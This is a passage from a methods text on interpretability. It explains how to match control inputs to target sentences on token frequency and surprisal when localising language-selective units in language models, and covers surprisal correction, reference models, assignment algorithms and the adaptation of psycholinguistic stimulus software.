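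Accuracy on some individual paradigms also changed much more than the small average. Averaged over six of the base models, accuracy on one type of passive fell by 14 points, while accuracy on agreement across a distracting noun rose by 9. The falls are largest where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. For example, a reader must know both verbs to tell that "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not. Agreement depends more on visible endings, and rare words may remove misleading combinations that the model has often seen.

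People also find some of these items difficult. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms. In the eight paradigms chosen because models did worse on rare words, the share of pairs the speakers could not decide rose from 15.6% for common words to 32.5% for the rarest. Their accuracy on the pairs they could decide fell from 97.7% to 87.7%.

FreqBLiMP measures behaviour and does not locate units. A model could be equally accurate on common and rare words while using different components, or have very different activations for the two. The benchmark can still guide researchers on which sentences they can safely make rarer. Sentences that test agreement should still engage the capability with rarer words. With passives, matching on frequency could also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to find.

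### A procedure for matching frequency

1. **Choose the measure.** Use token frequency for nonword controls, and both word and token frequency for real-word controls. Take the counts from the model's own training data if they are public, and otherwise name the substitute.
2. **Look up the exact form.** "Walk" may be much more common than "walked", so matching on the lemma, or dictionary form, can leave the actual inputs unbalanced. White and Arase check each inflected form separately.
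3. **Separate function words from content words.** In the localiser example quoted earlier, half of the sentence's 12 words are function words such as "the" and "of", while the nonword list has none. Either keep the same function words in both sets, as FreqBLiMP does, or report the two kinds of word in separate rows of the audit table.
4. **Compare whole distributions.** If a sentence has six function words with a Zipf value of 7 and six content words with a value of 4, its mean is 5.5. Twelve control words with a value of 5.5 would have the same mean but no word as common or as rare as any in the sentence.
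5. **Control what changes with frequency.** Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised. Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase words that were single tokens, and gave every band the same distribution of word lengths. This left 703 words in each of four bands. A fifth band, for the rarest words, had only 97 lowercase words, so they excluded it from the main comparison.
6. **Check the words that carry the contrast.** In several FreqBLiMP paradigms, too few suitable verbs or adjectives were rare enough, and White and Arase used the nearest available ones. In some of these paradigms, none of the critical words in the grammatical sentences fell inside the rarest band, even though the other words did.

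Step 4 will often fail for nonword lists, because few word fragments are as common as "the" or "of". If the two distributions barely overlap, a regression can't reliably correct for the difference either, so the researcher should choose different controls or narrow the claim. Even lists that match closely on frequency can still differ considerably in surprisal. For the 225 Spanish nouns that Portillo López studied, the correlation between frequency and surprisal was only −0.20 to −0.38.

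## Matching surprisal

A rare word can be predictable in context. "Ado" is rare, but it is almost certain after "without further". Two sets of inputs can therefore contain exactly the same words and still differ in surprisal by several bits per word, as sentences and their scrambled versions usually do.

### Adding up surprisal over a word

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so the researcher has to work out the surprisal of a word that has several. The probability of a three-token word is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

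−log₂(p₁p₂p₃) = −log₂p₁ − log₂p₂ − log₂p₃

A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Suppose a nonword splits into three tokens of 12, 9 and 7 bits, for a total of 28 bits, or about 9.3 per token. Compared with a one-token word of 8 bits, the nonword is only 1.3 bits higher per token but 20 bits higher in total. These totals correspond to probabilities of 1 in 256 for the word and about 1 in 268 million for the nonword.

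Matching surprisal per token therefore doesn't match it per word when token counts differ. A three-token nonword that averages 8 bits per token matches a one-token word of 8 bits on the average, but its total is 24 bits. To total 8 bits, its tokens would have to average 2.7, so the later tokens would have to be almost predictable from the earlier ones, and such a string is probably a real word. Both measures can match only if the two sets also have the same number of tokens per item, which is another reason to build nonwords with a set number of tokens.

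The measure that matters most depends on where the researcher reads activations. For an average over all tokens, it is surprisal per token, and for a reading at one critical word, it is the surprisal of that word. For a reading at the final token, as in the language localiser, the relevant quantities are the surprisal of that token, which the model computed at the previous position, and the model's uncertainty about the next token, which it computes at the final token. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 tokens, the entropy is 10 bits. A unit could respond to either the final token's surprisal or the entropy, so both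 belong in the audit table.

### Correcting for tokens that begin with a space

Many tokenisers, including those of the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral, attach the space between two words to the front of the second word's first token. Simply summing the surprisals of a word's tokens therefore gives the wrong value, because the sum leaves out the probability that the word ends after its last token. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) and *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) pointed this out at about the same time and derived the same correction.

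Oh and Schuler compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". "Matron" fits better, but GPT-2 splits it into " mat" and "ron", so the product of its token probabilities can never exceed the probability of " mat". Summing token surprisals therefore makes "mat" look at least as predictable as "matron" in every context. The error arises because the probability of the token " mat" covers every word that begins with that token. Counting all of it for "mat", and part of it again for "matron", can make the probabilities of all possible words add up to more than 1.

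The correction multiplies the word's probability by the chance that a new word begins after it, and divides by the chance that a new word begins before it. In bits:

word surprisal = sum of token surprisals + boundary after − boundary before

Each boundary term is the negative logarithm of the combined probability that the text ends there or that the next token is one that could begin a new word. The values below are invented for a case where the model predicts "ron" after " mat" and gives a new word a probability of only 1/16, which is a surprisal of 4 bits.

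| Word | Sum of tokens | Boundary after | Boundary before | Corrected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matron | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| mat | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| in (after "mat") | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The correction reverses the order of "mat" and "matron". It also moves 4 bits from "in" to "mat", the word that caused them. One pass through the model supplies all the probabilities, so the correction takes almost no extra computing time.

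The correction adds the surprisal of each word boundary to the word before it and subtracts it from the word after it, so the terms cancel and the sentence's total barely changes. It therefore matters little for matching whole inputs, but it can matter a lot for a single word. According to Oh and Schuler, the correction is largest next to boundaries to which the model assigns low probability, such as the end of a clause where it predicts a comma. They recommend the correction for interpretability research as well as for studies of human reading.

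Nonword lists probably contain many unexpected boundaries, because a model has little basis for guessing where an invented string ends. The simple sum would add the surprisal of each nonword's ending to the item after it. If truncation cuts a list off in the middle of "elibonce", that item has no end and so no word surprisal, though the researcher can still compute the surprisal of its remaining tokens.

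If a full stop or comma counts as the end of a word, tokens that begin with punctuation have to count as boundaries too. Otherwise the surprisal of the last word in every sentence will be far too high. Pimentel and Meister give a separate formula for the first word of a text, which usually has no space in front of it.

Neither paper found that the correction overturns earlier results. Pimentel and Meister repeated studies that use surprisal to predict reading times and found slightly better predictions with the correction. Oh and Schuler found slightly worse predictions on two of the same collections of texts, and suspect that different regression models explain the disagreement. The correction is justified because it gives valid probabilities, whether or not it improves predictions of reading times.

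The sum also covers only one way of splitting a word. A model learns from text in its normal tokenisation, so it gives other splits very little probability. If a researcher splits "advanced" into "ad/vanced" to match token counts, the word's measured surprisal will probably rise sharply, although the text is the same. Researchers therefore have to compute surprisal from the exact tokens the model receives.

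### Choosing the model that supplies the values

The obvious choice for computing surprisal is the model under study, since its surprisal measures how predictable an input is to that model. A phrase that appears thousands of times in one model's training data may be absent from another's.

But the model's surprisal values come from the same computation that the researcher wants to localise. The activations in the last block determine the model's probabilities, so choosing inputs by surprisal means choosing them partly by what the model's units did. If a researcher keeps only the ungrammatical sentences to which the model assigns no more surprisal than to their grammatical partners, most of them will be sentences in which the model failed to detect the error. The contrast may then reveal very little, even if the model has units that detect errors, because the selection removed the cases in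 which those units did so.

Taking surprisal from a different model weakens this selection effect but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar text are likely to miss many of the same errors. The inputs are also matched less closely, so some of the imbalance in the studied model's own surprisal will remain. If the two models have different tokenisers, their surprisals can be compared only as totals per word or per input.

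The reference model can also be much simpler, such as an n-gram model, which captures common phrases but not grammatical relations that span a longer distance. In a study of grammar, matching on n-gram surprisal could remove differences in phrase familiarity while keeping most of the differences in predictability that come from grammar. Whichever reference model researchers choose, they should also report how much the matched inputs still differ in surprisal under the studied model.

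### How far surprisal and frequency overlap

Rare words tend to be surprising, so matching on frequency already removes part of the difference in surprisal. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured the overlap between frequency and surprisal while studying why surprisal predicts how novel people find a metaphor. They computed the surprisal of 15,155 metaphorical content words, each in its original sentence, with eight Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They summed surprisal over each word's tokens, applied the correction for leading spaces, and put a start-of-text token before each sentence so that its first word also had a context.

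All eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and the data are public, so Momen and Zarrieß could count how often each word occurred in training. They used the negative logarithm of this count, which is high for rare words. Its rank correlation with surprisal was 0.61 in the smallest model and fell steadily with size, to 0.44 in the largest. With general word frequencies from the wordfreq software instead, the correlation was 0.57 in the smallest model and 0.40 in the largest.

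They also followed the smallest model through 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The correlation with training frequency was 0.30 after the first step and 0.95 after step 128, when the model had been trained on about 268 million tokens. It then fell to about 0.6 and stayed there. The model seems to have learned how common each word is first and how to use the context only later.

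Surprisal also predicted metaphor novelty best at step 128, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with about 0.45 at the end of training. But word frequency alone did slightly better than 0.62. Momen and Zarrieß conclude that surprisal from small or barely trained models may succeed more because of frequency than because of predictability in context.

These results matter when choosing a reference model. Matching on surprisal from the checkpoint at step 128 would be almost the same as matching on frequency. A small reference model has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its surprisal reflects context less than a large model's does.

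The correlations also allow a rough estimate of the surprisal gap that remains after frequency matching. In the invented audit table, the two sets differed by about 2 standard deviations in both frequency and surprisal. If surprisal and rarity correlate at 0.44 among the candidate controls, closing the frequency gap reduces the surprisal gap by about 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 standard deviations, which leaves about 1.1. At a correlation of 0.61, about 0.8 remains. The data cover only content words used as metaphors, so the correlation could be different in text that includes function words or nonwords. Regression can further separate surprisal from frequency by removing the part of surprisal that frequency predicts.

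### Word lists that are as surprising as sentences

Scrambling an ordinary sentence makes it much less predictable. One way around this is to start with sentences that are already hard to predict, so that scrambling them adds little surprisal. Zhao and Brennan (2025), in *Probing LLM-brain alignment when structure dissociates from statistics*, an abstract for that year's meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language, describe materials of this kind. They wrote three types of sentence:

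- normal sentences, such as "Bright colorful flowers bloom richly"
- syntactic prose, which is grammatical but makes no sense, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"
- Jabberwocky, which uses invented words with English endings, such as "Rupe sleen althes rore smountly"

Shuffling the words of each type produced three more conditions, and each of the six has 80 items. The normal sentences have low surprisal, and Zhao and Brennan matched the other five conditions on surprisal from GPT-2 XL.

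| Comparison | Main difference | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences and syntactic prose | Whether the words make sense together | Different |
| Normal sentences and their shuffled versions | Grammar and the meaning of the whole | Different |
| Syntactic prose and its shuffled version | Grammar and the meaning of the whole | Matched |
| Syntactic prose and Jabberwocky | Real words and the meaning they combine to form | Matched |
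| Jabberwocky and its shuffled version | Grammar | Matched |

The last comparison is the most specific because the two sets differ mainly in grammar. Neither has meaningful words, and both are about equally unpredictable.

The evidence for the match is a non-significant test, F(5, 395) = 1.60, p = 0.177. The 5 normally means that a test compared six conditions, and it is unclear which ones this test covered. The size of the differences is more informative than the p-value. If the conditions are independent sets of 80 items, an F of 1.60 means that their averages vary by about 0.14 standard deviations, and the two furthest apart can differ by roughly 0.4 standard deviations at most. That is much smaller than the difference of 2 standard deviations in the audit example, but not negligible for a unit that responds strongly to surprisal. Invented words also split into more tokens than real ones,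 so syntactic prose and Jabberwocky can't match closely on both surprisal per word and surprisal per token.

Zhao and Brennan built these materials to compare language models with electrical brain activity (EEG) in 35 readers, rather than to locate units. In a pilot analysis, they could tell original from shuffled strings in every condition using the activations of a smaller GPT-2 model. This suggests that information about word order remains after surprisal is balanced, though some of it may not be about grammar. Jabberwocky sentences such as the one above end in "-ly", while a shuffled version can end in any word, and a classifier could tell the two apart by that alone.

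Matching at a high level of surprisal also leaves only bizarre sentences. Units that build up an ordinary meaning may respond weakly to them, so a contrast between syntactic prose and its shuffled version could miss those units.

### Agreement errors and the surprisal they cause

Pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences avoid most of the problems with nonwords, but the two sentences in each pair still differ in surprisal, because an error is usually unexpected.

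*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* shows how hard this difference is to control. The study located the top 1% of units in each of seven models for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, using 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon. The selections were stable, with 63% to 95% of units shared between sets located separately on two halves of a phenomenon's pairs. Disabling the located units lowered accuracy on other pairs by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units, although the effect ranged from under 1% in one model to 21% in another.

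One control tested whether this stability came from BLiMP's sentence templates or from units with extreme activations. The researchers took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the procedure. The two halves shared only 1.03% of their units, about what chance gives when each selection contains 1% of a model's units. This rules out explanations that don't depend on a real difference between the sets. It can't rule out surprisal, because relabelling removes the differences in both surprisal and grammar.

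In a second, closer control, the researchers replaced the first noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar frequency (within one Zipf point) and length (within three letters). They checked by hand that about 1,000 of the new pairs contained no grammatical errors, then located the units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. The table shows how much these and other sets of units overlap with the agreement units.

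| Units located with | Share in common with agreement units |
|---|---|
| Other types of agreement error | 15–23% |
| Substituted nouns and verbs | 13% |
| Errors unrelated to agreement | 6–8% |
| Random selection | 1% |

The researchers conclude that agreement units mainly capture grammatical distinctions, because the overlap is somewhat lower for word substitutions than for other agreement errors. But the overlap is higher for substitutions than for other kinds of grammatical errors, which is hard to explain if the shared units respond only to grammar. Surprisal may explain this, since a randomly chosen noun is often unexpected. Agreement errors and substitutions also both tend to change a noun or a verb, so the shared units could instead be responding to those words. The researchers matched the substitutes on frequency and length but not on surprisal, so the results can't distinguish between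 these explanations.

Matching surprisal within each pair would not solve the problem. A model passes a BLiMP item only if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and therefore a lower total surprisal, than the ungrammatical one. Keeping only pairs with closely matched surprisal would leave items on which the model barely distinguishes the two sentences, and requiring that the grammatical sentence have no advantage would leave only items the model fails.

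Balancing surprisal between sets of different sentences is more promising, using the odd but grammatical sentences of Leivada and colleagues. Nonsense such as "a glass of cold laptops" is too surprising, but milder oddities come closer. In seven of eight models, sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold tears" did not differ significantly in surprisal from ungrammatical ones such as "a glass of water cold". The estimated differences in those seven models were between −0.2 and 1.3, while both types scored at least 7.8 higher than ordinary sentences with a less common ending. The confidence intervals reach as high as 2.8, so a researcher should measure the surprisal of the sentences and choose among them before treating the sets as balanced. In the eighth model, the odd sentences were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones.

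A localiser could then use ordinary, odd and ungrammatical sentences, and keep only the units that distinguish the ungrammatical sentences from both other sets. Using the odd sentences as the only control would be a mistake, because they also differ from the ungrammatical ones in meaning, and the contrast could select units that respond to strange ideas.

### Whether surprisal should be matched at all

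Some researchers would treat the difference in surprisal as a nuisance. Typos, false statements and unlikely events all raise surprisal. If a unit responds to all of them, it would be misleading to call it a grammar unit just because it also responds to agreement errors. The results of Leivada and colleagues support this view, since a model's surprisal alone doesn't distinguish ungrammatical sentences from ones that are just odd.

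The opposing view is that predictability is part of language processing. A language model learns grammar because grammar helps it predict words, and part of its knowledge that "the keys" takes a plural verb is the higher probability it assigns to "are". Matching inputs on surprisal would then remove some of the capability being studied along with the confound.

Brain research gives this second view some support. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, recorded fMRI responses from five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They trained a regression to predict the language network's response from GPT-2 XL's activations, then used it to search about 1.8 million sentences for those predicted to produce the strongest and weakest responses. In three new participants, the 250 sentences chosen for a strong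 response raised activity by 86% over the original sentences, and the 250 chosen for a weak response lowered it by 98%. The first group included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the second included "We were sitting on the couch".

Tuckute and colleagues then looked for sentence properties that explain the responses. Less probable sentences produced stronger responses, with a correlation of −0.30 between log probability and activity over the original 1,000 sentences. Ratings of grammaticality and plausibility each explained variation that surprisal and the other rating did not. Responses were strongest for sentences in the middle of both scales. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a string has to resemble language to engage the network at all, and that among strings that do, the response grows with processing difficulty.

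So predictability affects the human language network, and a localiser that removed every effect of it would give an incomplete picture of that network. But in the same data, grammaticality and plausibility still had an effect after the analysis accounted for surprisal, and surprisal alone gave much less accurate predictions than GPT-2 XL's activations. A contrast that balances surprisal should therefore still show an effect, at least in the brain.

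Nonword lists are more surprising than sentences, and among sentences, the human language network responds more strongly to those with higher surprisal. If that trend extended to nonword lists, surprisal would make the network respond more to the lists, but it responds more to sentences. Surprisal is therefore unlikely to explain the human localiser's result. This argument doesn't apply to language models, because their units can respond to surprisal in either direction, and the localiser favours units that respond more strongly to less surprising input.

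The two designs support different conclusions about a unit:

| Outcome | Surprisal left unmatched | Surprisal matched |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast selects the unit | It responds to the capability, to predictability or to both | Average predictability is unlikely to explain its response |
| The contrast doesn't select the unit | Its response is weak, or two effects cancel | It may still contribute to the capability through prediction |

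Suppose a unit's activation is 0.2 higher on sentences than on control inputs because of their grammar, and another 0.4 higher because they are 4 bits less surprising. With 240 inputs per set and a standard deviation of 1, its t-value is about 6.6 without matching on surprisal and 2.2 with it, so a top-1% cutoff might select the unit only without matching. Leaving it out is an error if the researcher wants every unit that helps the model process sentences, but reasonable if the claim is that the located units respond to grammar specifically, because two thirds of the unmatched difference comes from predictability.

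## Selecting a balanced set of controls

Each property a researcher matches rules out more of the available controls. Psycholinguists have faced this problem for decades. In *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, Cutler (1981) asked whether they would still be able to run any experiments in 1990. The problem is easier with language models, because a program can generate and measure thousands of candidate inputs, far more than a person could read in a scanner. That allows the following procedure.

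1. **Build a pool of candidates.** Generate many more control inputs than the study needs. Surprisal depends on context, so each candidate should be a complete sentence or list, not a single word.
2. **Group the pool by token count.** Tokenise all targets and candidates with the studied model's tokeniser. A target can only receive a control with exactly the same number of tokens.
3. **Measure frequency and surprisal.** Measure surprisal over the text that matters for the reading, such as one critical word or the whole input. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) separates this region from the units into which a model divides the text, and provides a toolkit for choosing the units freely.
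4. **Define a distance.** Express each difference between a target and a candidate in standard deviations, and combine the differences into one number.
5. **Set a maximum distance.** Pairs further apart than this are not allowed, even if a target then has no control.
6. **Assign controls to targets**, using each control at most once.
7. **Audit the result.** Calculate the standardised mean differences again, including those for properties that played no part in the matching. If the sets fail, enlarge the pool or change the design.

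### How large the pool should be

The number of candidates needed depends mainly on how far the targets lie from the pool's average. Suppose frequency and surprisal are normally distributed and independent within the pool, and a control must be within 0.2 standard deviations of its target on both measures.

| Target's distance from the pool average on each measure | Candidates close enough on one measure | Close enough on both | Number in a pool of 10,000 |
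|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 15.9% | 2.5% | 251 |
| 1 SD | 9.7% | 0.9% | 94 |
| 2 SD | 2.2% | 0.05% | 5 |

In the invented audit table, the targets and controls differed by about 2 standard deviations on both measures, so a typical target would be in the last row. That row understates the number of suitable candidates, because frequency and surprisal are correlated. At the correlation of 0.44 that Momen and Zarrieß found for the largest Pythia model, the number rises from 5 to about 18. But if only a tenth of the pool has the right token count, fewer than 2 of the 18 remain, and other targets may need the same ones. A pool of 100,000 would be more realistic.

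A larger pool doesn't help much if it recombines the same few words. White and Arase found that the original BLiMP's vocabulary was too small to produce enough sentences with rare words. They added nouns, verbs and adjectives, mostly from a public dictionary database, and labelled each with the grammatical features that the sentence templates require. Their rarest band contains 15,111 different lemmas, compared with 2,607 in all of the original benchmark.

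### Measuring distance and setting a limit

If a target has a Zipf value of z and a surprisal of u, and a candidate has values of z′ and u′, the distance between them is

d = √(((z − z′)/s)² + ((u − u′)/r)²)

Here s and r are the standard deviations of Zipf value and surprisal. With s = 1 Zipf point and r = 2 bits, a candidate that is 0.3 points rarer and 1 bit more surprising than its target differs by 0.3 standard deviations in Zipf value and 0.5 in surprisal. The distance is √(0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.58.

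This distance, d, limits how much the measured confounds can contribute to a contrast. If a unit responds linearly, with slopes of b₁ and b₂ per standard deviation, the two confounds can change the difference within a pair by at most √(b₁² + b₂²) × d. Unit A in the audit example had slopes of 0.3 per Zipf point and −0.1 per bit, which are 0.3 and −0.2 per standard deviation, so its limit is 0.36 × d. If no pair is more than 0.25 apart, frequency and surprisal together can add at most 0.09 to the difference in means, or about 1 to the t-value with 240 inputs per set. A researcher can calculate the maximum distance from the largest contribution to t that seems tolerable.

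A limit on the total difference still allows a pair to differ by the full amount on one property. If frequency matters more than surprisal, frequency should also have its own limit. Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020) give an example of separate limits in *LexOPS*, where their software for choosing word stimuli matches words exactly on length and to within 0.2 Zipf points on frequency.

### Greedy and optimal assignment

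Once the distances are known, someone has to decide which target gets which control. A greedy method takes the targets one at a time and gives each the closest control that is still free. An optimal method considers all the targets together and minimises the total distance. The two can give very different results even with two targets and two controls:

| | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 2 |
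| Target 2 | 1.5 | 6 |

The greedy method first pairs target 1 with control A, for a mismatch of 1. That leaves control B for target 2, for a mismatch of 6 and a total of 7. The optimal method pairs target 1 with B and target 2 with A, which lowers the total to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 because target 2's match improves by much more than target 1's worsens.

Greedy assignment can also discard targets unnecessarily. With a maximum distance of 2, it pairs target 1 with A and then has to discard target 2 because B is too far away, while optimal assignment keeps both targets.

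The greedy result depends on the order in which targets are matched. Starting with target 2 would have given the optimal total of 3.5. *Using Monte-Carlo simulation to test predictions about the time-course of semantic and lexical access in reading* describes a greedy procedure that chooses a word at random from one group and pairs it with the best match in the other. A random order prevents the same targets from always being matched first, but some orders will still give poor totals. Matching the targets with the fewest suitable candidates first usually helps.

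Researchers have little reason to settle for greedy matching in a localiser study, because standard software can solve the assignment problem exactly, taking seconds for a few hundred targets and several thousand candidates. Inputs with different token counts can never be paired, so the researcher can solve each token-count group separately without increasing the total distance. The choice of method matters most when good controls are scarce. If every target has dozens of close candidates, few targets compete for the same one, and the two methods give similar results.

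### Matching pairs or balancing whole sets

The language localiser uses a Welch test, which does not depend on how sentences are paired with nonword lists. The two sets therefore only need to have the same distributions, and the researcher could skip the pairing.

Psycholinguists have software for both approaches. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two programs. Match searches for pairs that are similar on the control properties. SOS starts with a random selection and makes random swaps that bring the sets closer together overall.

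Liben-Nowell and colleagues used a third method, an integer linear program. Each candidate has a variable that is 1 if it is selected and 0 otherwise. A solver looks for values that give two sets of the required size whose averages differ by no more than 0.05 standard deviations on any control property. This problem is harder than assigning pairs, and no known method solves every large case quickly, but an off-the-shelf solver solved it for their pool of 1,081 words.

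Balancing whole sets discards fewer inputs than matching individual pairs. A target with unusually frequent tokens can stay even if no control is close to it, as long as differences among the other inputs offset it. But equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions, so the researcher may need extra constraints, such as the same number of targets and controls in each combination of frequency band and surprisal band. Closely matched pairs mostly meet such constraints without the researcher having to impose them.

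Pairs can also make the contrast more sensitive if the researcher uses a paired test instead of the Welch test. With 240 pairs and a difference of half a standard deviation, the Welch test gives a t of 5.5. If activations within a pair correlate at 0.5, a paired test gives 7.7, because it removes the variation that the two inputs share. A correlation that high is likely only when the two inputs have more in common than frequency and surprisal, as a sentence and its scrambled version do.

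A limit on the distance within pairs doesn't guarantee balanced averages. If the candidate pool has rarer tokens than the targets, the closest candidate to each target will usually have slightly rarer tokens too. Every pair could be within 0.25 standard deviations while the control set's average frequency is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A good compromise is to match in pairs and also require the set averages to agree to within 0.05 standard deviations. At a slope of 0.3, a remaining difference of that size adds less than 0.2 to t.

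### Adapting psycholinguistic software to tokens

Researchers who need nonwords can start with a generator. Keuleers and Brysbaert's *Wuggy* (2010) takes a word as a template and produces nonwords with the same syllable structure and similar transition frequencies between the parts of syllables. New, Bourgin and colleagues (*UniPseudo*, 2023) write that Wuggy first looks for parts as frequent as the template's, then gradually relaxes this requirement until it finds a candidate.

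New and colleagues' generator, UniPseudo, makes nonwords from any list of words of the same length. It records which three-letter sequences occur at each position, chooses one to start the nonword, and then adds sequences that each begin with the last two letters so far. It chooses common sequences more often. From a list of French words, it built "tensus" out of "ten" (from "tennis"), "ens" ("pensée"), "nsu" ("consul") and "sus" ("dessus"). The nonwords resemble the words in the list, so English verbs ending in "-ed" give results such as "beaped" and "dramed", which would suit Jabberwocky sentences.

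Changing one or two letters of a real word is simpler, but New and colleagues warn that readers can sometimes recognise the original, as in "addomen" for "abdomen". Kaplan and colleagues found that language models can sometimes recognise words with typos too, so controls made this way would partly engage word recognition.

Neither generator takes tokens into account, so the lists need the same check as nonwords made to a token budget. A researcher could also apply UniPseudo's method to tokens directly. New and colleagues point out that the program can generate spoken nonwords if the user represents each speech sound by a single character. Representing each token by a single character should work too. Suppose a tokeniser produced "inter/est/ing" and "under/est/imate". The program could then use pairs of neighbouring tokens to produce "inter/est/imate". This nonword has three tokens, and both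 transitions occur in real words, so it should be less surprising than one made by shuffling tokens at random. The method can't produce new two-token items, because each pair is already a whole word.

The selection programs need less adaptation, since they work with whatever properties the user supplies. Armstrong, Watson and Plaut describe their program SOS, in *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli*, as a formal version of a heuristic that researchers use by hand. Taylor and colleagues' LexOPS accepts any match within the tolerances instead of looking for the best one. It picks an item at random from one condition, then picks one at random from the unused items in the other conditions that match it. If there are none, it discards the first item and tries another.

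LexOPS's built-in measures describe words as people read and hear them. Taylor and colleagues use it to find replacements for "butterfly" with the same number of letters, similar frequency and concreteness, and a later age of acquisition. It returns "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery". All have nine letters, but the search does not ensure that they have the same number of tokens. The program also accepts any table of items and properties, and Taylor and colleagues suggest using it to select photographs of faces. For a localiser, each row of the table should be a complete input.

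| Program | What it aims for | What to add for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wuggy | Nonwords with the template's syllable structure and similar transition frequencies | A check of token count and token frequency in the finished list |
| UniPseudo | Nonwords with typical letter sequences at each position | The same check, or tokens in place of letters |
| Match | Pairs that are similar on each property | Exact token count, token frequency and surprisal |
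| SOS | Sets that best satisfy the user's constraints | The same measures, with constraints on their spread as well as their average |
| LexOPS | Random items within fixed tolerances | A column for each token measure, with a tolerance of zero for token count |

If the localiser reads the final token, all three selection programs also need the model's entropy at that token and the expected Zipf value of the next token.

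### What strict matching discards

Tight limits reduce the number of usable inputs. Just requiring equal token counts left White and Arase with 20.7% of their pairs. Taylor and colleagues note that the pool also shrinks when a control property correlates strongly with the property that defines the conditions. This is usually true of nonword lists, which differ from sentences in surprisal largely because they aren't sentences.

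The selected inputs may also be atypical, whether they are nonword lists as predictable as sentences or the bizarre sentences in Zhao and Brennan's materials. Since Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, psycholinguists have treated the items in an experiment as a sample from a larger population, much like the participants. If the sample consists of the oddest sentences in the population, the units located with it may not be the ones that matter for ordinary text.

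Liben-Nowell and colleagues tested how far conclusions depend on which matched items a researcher selects. They used data from 94 people who had tried to identify spoken words through background chatter, with 30 to 32 people hearing each word. They studied three properties of the 1,081 words: frequency, the number of similar-sounding words, and the clustering coefficient, which measures how many of those similar-sounding words also sound like one another. Across the full set, frequency and the number of similar-sounding words clearly affected accuracy, but the clustering coefficient did not.

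They then repeated the usual experiment 5,000 times for each property. Each time they drew 50 words with a low value and 50 with a high value, balanced on the control properties to within 0.05 standard deviations, and ran a t-test. The frequency effect was significant in 73% of the draws and the effect of similar words in 54%, so a researcher with a single matched set would have missed the second effect almost half the time. The clustering coefficient had a significant effect in 105 of the 5,000 draws, positive in 64 and negative in 41. Earlier studies that selected balanced sets had reported a negative effect.

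Part of the lost sensitivity comes from splitting a continuous property into low and high groups. Researchers do this when they compare easy and hard arithmetic problems, but not when they compare sentences with nonword lists. The variation between draws matters for any localiser with few inputs, such as the false-belief localiser, which has 10 stories per set.

It is best to discard controls and keep every target, so that the claim still applies to the sentences the researcher set out to study. If some targets must be dropped, the audit should compare the remaining ones with the original set. If the average Zipf value falls from 5.0 to 4.4, for example, the result applies to sentences with rarer words than the original set.

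### Regression to the mean

Those lower averages cause another problem if the frequency measure contains random error. Suppose the researcher's sentences average 5.0 and the nonword lists 3.0, and matching leaves two subsets that both average 4.4. The selected sentences appear to have rarer tokens than usual for sentences, and the selected lists appear to have more common tokens than usual for lists. Some of them do, but others only appear to because random error moved their measured frequency towards 4.4. The true average therefore lies between 4.4 and 5.0 for the selected sentences and between 3.0 and 4.4 for the selected lists.

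The size of this effect depends on the measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. With a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, only 80% of a subset's apparent distance from its group average is expected to be real. The true average is then 5.0 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.52 for the sentences and 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 4.12 for the lists. The audit table shows no difference, but a difference of 0.4 Zipf points remains. In general:

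remaining difference = (1 − reliability) × original difference

This is the same fraction of bias that Steiner and Kim found after adjustment for an imperfect measure. For a unit with a slope of 0.3 per Zipf point, it adds about 1.3 to t. Closer matching doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on how close the measured values are.

Token counts and the studied model's own surprisal for a particular input don't have this problem, because they are exact. Word frequencies from a substitute corpus do contain error, especially for rare words, whose counts may be very small. Surprisal from a reference model also only approximates how predictable a text is to the studied model.

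A simple check is to match the groups using one frequency list and compare them again using another. If the errors in the two lists are independent, matching on the first can't have selected for errors in the second, so any difference that reappears there is probably real. Starting with groups that are closer in frequency is a more effective remedy. At a reliability of 0.8, an original difference of 0.5 Zipf points leaves a difference of 0.1 after matching, while an original difference of 2 leaves 0.4.

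### Drawing several sets and fixing them in advance

Because results can vary so much between matched sets, a researcher should draw several control sets that pass the same audit. Five sets for 240 targets require 1,200 controls, which is another reason for a large pool. The sets shouldn't share inputs, since that would make the results look more stable than they are. The researcher can then compare the units located with each set to see how much the choice of controls matters.

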